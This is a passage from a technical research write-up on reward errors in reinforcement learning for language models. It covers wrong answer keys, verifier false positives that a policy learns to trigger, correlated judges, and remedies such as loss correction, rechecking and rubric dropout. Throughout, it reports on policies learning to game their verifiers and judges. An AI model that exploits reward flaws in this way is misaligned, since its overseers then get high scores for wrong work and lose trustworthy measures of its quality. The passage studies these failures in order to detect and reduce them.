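MATH-500 may also be a poor test of whether rewards need to be correct. Lv and colleagues trained the same Qwen model by rewarding common reasoning phrases without checking answers, and accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before declining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in its pretraining data. Correct rewards produced clear gains, while random or incorrect rewards produced small, unstable gains or none. High scores on MATH-500 after training on bad rewards may therefore partly reflect what the model already knew.

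### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one of the datasets behind reports that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. They found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right, removed those, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. The model's accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

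Human mistakes did similar harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 62% of them. Five base models were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals.

These results are compatible with tolerance of random reversals, because a wrong answer key causes a different kind of error: the verifier rejects every right answer to the question. The false negative rate is then 100%, so J = −a, and training makes the policy worse whenever it produces the recorded wrong answer. In the mathematics experiment, the model produced these wrong answers often because they came from its own earlier mistakes. An average J over the whole dataset would hide the negative J on these questions.

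### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Errors are more dangerous when they depend on something the policy controls. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error systematic if it depends on the question or the response, and random if it depends only on whether the response is right. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, built specific errors into an otherwise perfect verifier, and tracked reward and true accuracy. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

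| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts every response with a harmless feature | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts every response with a harmful feature | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false negatives did much less damage than the false positives, because the policy learned to avoid the rejected format. The harmless false-positive feature was compatible with correct reasoning, and the policy learned to include it in nearly every response. Nearly all rewards were then 1, so the advantages were close to zero and accuracy stopped improving. The harmful feature came with a way of answering that usually produced wrong results, and training reinforced it until the policy could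 barely do the task.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the true advantage, computed with the perfect verifier, over all responses with the feature. Common features with a negative average led to collapse, and those with a positive average led to a plateau. Rare features with a negative average usually disappeared during training, because correct answers earned reward without those features.

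The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one run with OLMo3-7B, the feature the verifier accepted appeared in 12.8% of responses before training, which puts J at about 0.85, yet accuracy ended at 2%. When a verifier accepted half the wrong answers at random, J was only 0.5, but the same model reached 87.4% accuracy. The first verifier's false positive rate rose as the policy learned to trigger the error, whereas a random error rate stays fixed.

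A policy does not always exploit an error in its reward. When the verifier accepted the harmful feature only half of the time, training was close to normal, probably because correct answers soon earned more reward than the feature did. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the feature, so the error had no effect on it. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which programming tests missed some mistakes. This raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed held-out accuracy, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. In another study they cite, however, five of ten training runs against a language-model judge collapsed after the policy found responses that the judge wrongly accepted.

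### Why a mask keeps confident errors

Uncertainty estimates detect variation, so they miss the error when a program always accepts a certain kind of wrong response. They also miss reward hacks that work on every reward model in an ensemble, because the models all give those responses high scores.

Masking can even increase the effect of a reward error that the judges share. In the earlier group with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, suppose the first response exploits a flaw common to all the judges, so they agree on its reward. The second response solves the problem in an unusual way, and the judges disagree about it. Masking the second response and leaving it out of the group statistics raises the first response's advantage from +1 to +1.41, so the policy learns more from the exploit and nothing from the real solution.

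Zhu and Kang observed a policy becoming more confident as it learned from bad rewards. With wrong answer keys, it earned 149% more reward on average than with correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its outputs also had 9% lower entropy, meaning they were less varied. A mask that kept labels matching the policy's confident answers would have included many of the worst labels.

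The same problem affects training without an answer key, where the policy's most common answer to each question serves as the label. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. The reward in this method is agreement with the majority answer, so the policy's answers agreed more often as the rewards became less accurate. Using agreement as a confidence score would have given these rewards more weight as their accuracy fell.

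### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges exposes a mistake only if some judges don't make it. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading language models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Under the usual formula for equally correlated votes, n votes with correlation r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Nine votes are equivalent to two when r is about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent votes.

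If nine independent judges each erred 20% of the time, their majority would be wrong only 2% of the time. Two independent judges with the same error rate, with ties broken at random, would be wrong 20% of the time, no better than one judge. Correlated errors make unanimity among nine judges much weaker evidence than it appears, but a disagreement mask treats unanimous verdicts as the safest. In the study, more sophisticated ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

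Errors are also more common on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, a language model working without an answer key, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. These figures come from a fixed set of answers rather than from policy training, but they suggest how much learning a verifier could block. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses to a hard problem are correct and GRPO samples them in groups of eight. With no verifier errors, at least one response in a group earns a reward 34% of the time. If the verifier independently rejects 49% of correct answers, this falls to 19%. If it also never accepts a wrong answer, every reward in the remaining groups is zero, so the policy learns nothing from them.

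Masking uncertain verdicts cannot restore these missing rewards. If the verifier rejects a right answer with high confidence, the mask leaves its reward at zero. If the verifier rejects it with low confidence, the mask keeps training from pushing the policy away from the answer, but doesn't teach the policy to repeat it. A mask that removes many hard problems would make rewards for right answers even scarcer.

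### Correcting rewards for known error rates

Most remedies work on some kinds of error and not others. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted the two kinds of loss correction to policy training. Their backward correction replaces a reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If both error rates are 20%, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.33 and a reward of 0 to −0.33. The corrected rewards then average 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones.

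However, this correction has no effect if GRPO standardises the rewards afterwards, because subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves the standardised values unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the standardised advantages.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, b. It gives accepted responses a coefficient of b and rejected ones b − 1. With b = 0.3 and a false positive rate of a = 0.1, right responses get an average coefficient of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and wrong ones get 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, which is −J, where J = 1 − a − b. The policy learns by moving away from wrong responses, and on average the update points in the same direction as it would with correct rewards.

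A developer can estimate b during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second verifier. Suppose the first verifier accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and the second verifier checks 70 of the rejected answers and finds 7 correct. Then about 70 of the 700 are probably correct, so b is about 70/370, or 19%. This assumes that the first verifier accepts no wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi found that forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the verifier rejected right answers in certain formats, but the two corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Zhu and Kang gave forward correction the true error rates in their mathematics experiments, where half of the answer keys were wrong, and found no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO. It also failed on the database queries. A single error rate for all questions doesn't identify the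 wrong answer keys. No one has tested the corrections on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. They would probably fail there, because a hack that the verifier accepts still gets the highest possible coefficient.

### Repairing false negatives

Another approach is to correct individual rewards. TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that it improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Unlike a mask, the second check can reward a correct answer to a hard problem. But it can also introduce new false positives, and TinyV's false positive rate is unreported.

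*TRUER* (2026) corrects both kinds of error when the policy's majority answer serves as the label, using a separate model trained to recognise errors. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, the share of correct rewards rose only from 95.5% to 96.4%, but this closed 68% of the accuracy gap between majority-vote training and training with true answers. For Qwen3-1.7B on a set of competition problems, the share rose from 74.8% to 89.2%, but this closed only 39% of the gap. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but it is another sign that the number of wrong rewards does not determine how much they reduce accuracy.

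### Randomly varying the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make reward errors harder to exploit without identifying them. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini judged each response against a list of criteria, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, periodically scored the policy on different questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but then Sonnet's fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising on the medical questions.

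Rubric dropout removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. Every response to a question is scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare the responses. A response that is better on many criteria keeps its lead at most steps, while one whose lead depends on a single criterion loses it whenever that criterion is removed. Dropout can be less effective when several criteria reward the same shortcut. If three criteria do so and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested removing similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

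With the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with half of the criteria removed. The gain on medical questions was smaller, from 28.2% to 30.1%. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score fell from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse than using the ordinary rubric.

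Yang and colleagues varied the criteria but not the judge. If the judge overrates a certain style on every criterion, removing half of the criteria leaves that bias in place. The stronger judge may also share some of the training judge's errors.

| Remedy | Errors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for error rates | Random errors and format-dependent false negatives | Improved accuracy |
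| Correction for error rates | Wrong answer keys | No consistent improvement |
| Rechecking rejected answers | Natural false negatives of rule-based checkers | Improved accuracy |
| Rubric dropout | A judge's exploitable errors on rubric criteria | Slowed the decline in quality |

### Checking verdicts that look certain

A trusted verifier can catch confident errors if it also checks responses with low estimated uncertainty. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier every tenth step was enough to overcome most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. The policy usually still produced the feature that the faulty verifier accepted, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

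Uncertainty-based routing would have missed these errors because the faulty verifier's verdicts showed no uncertainty. A developer who can run only a few trusted checks could use some on uncertain responses and the rest on a random sample of high-reward ones. The random checks would also help estimate how often the policy is rewarded for wrong answers, and repeating them during training would show whether this is becoming more common.
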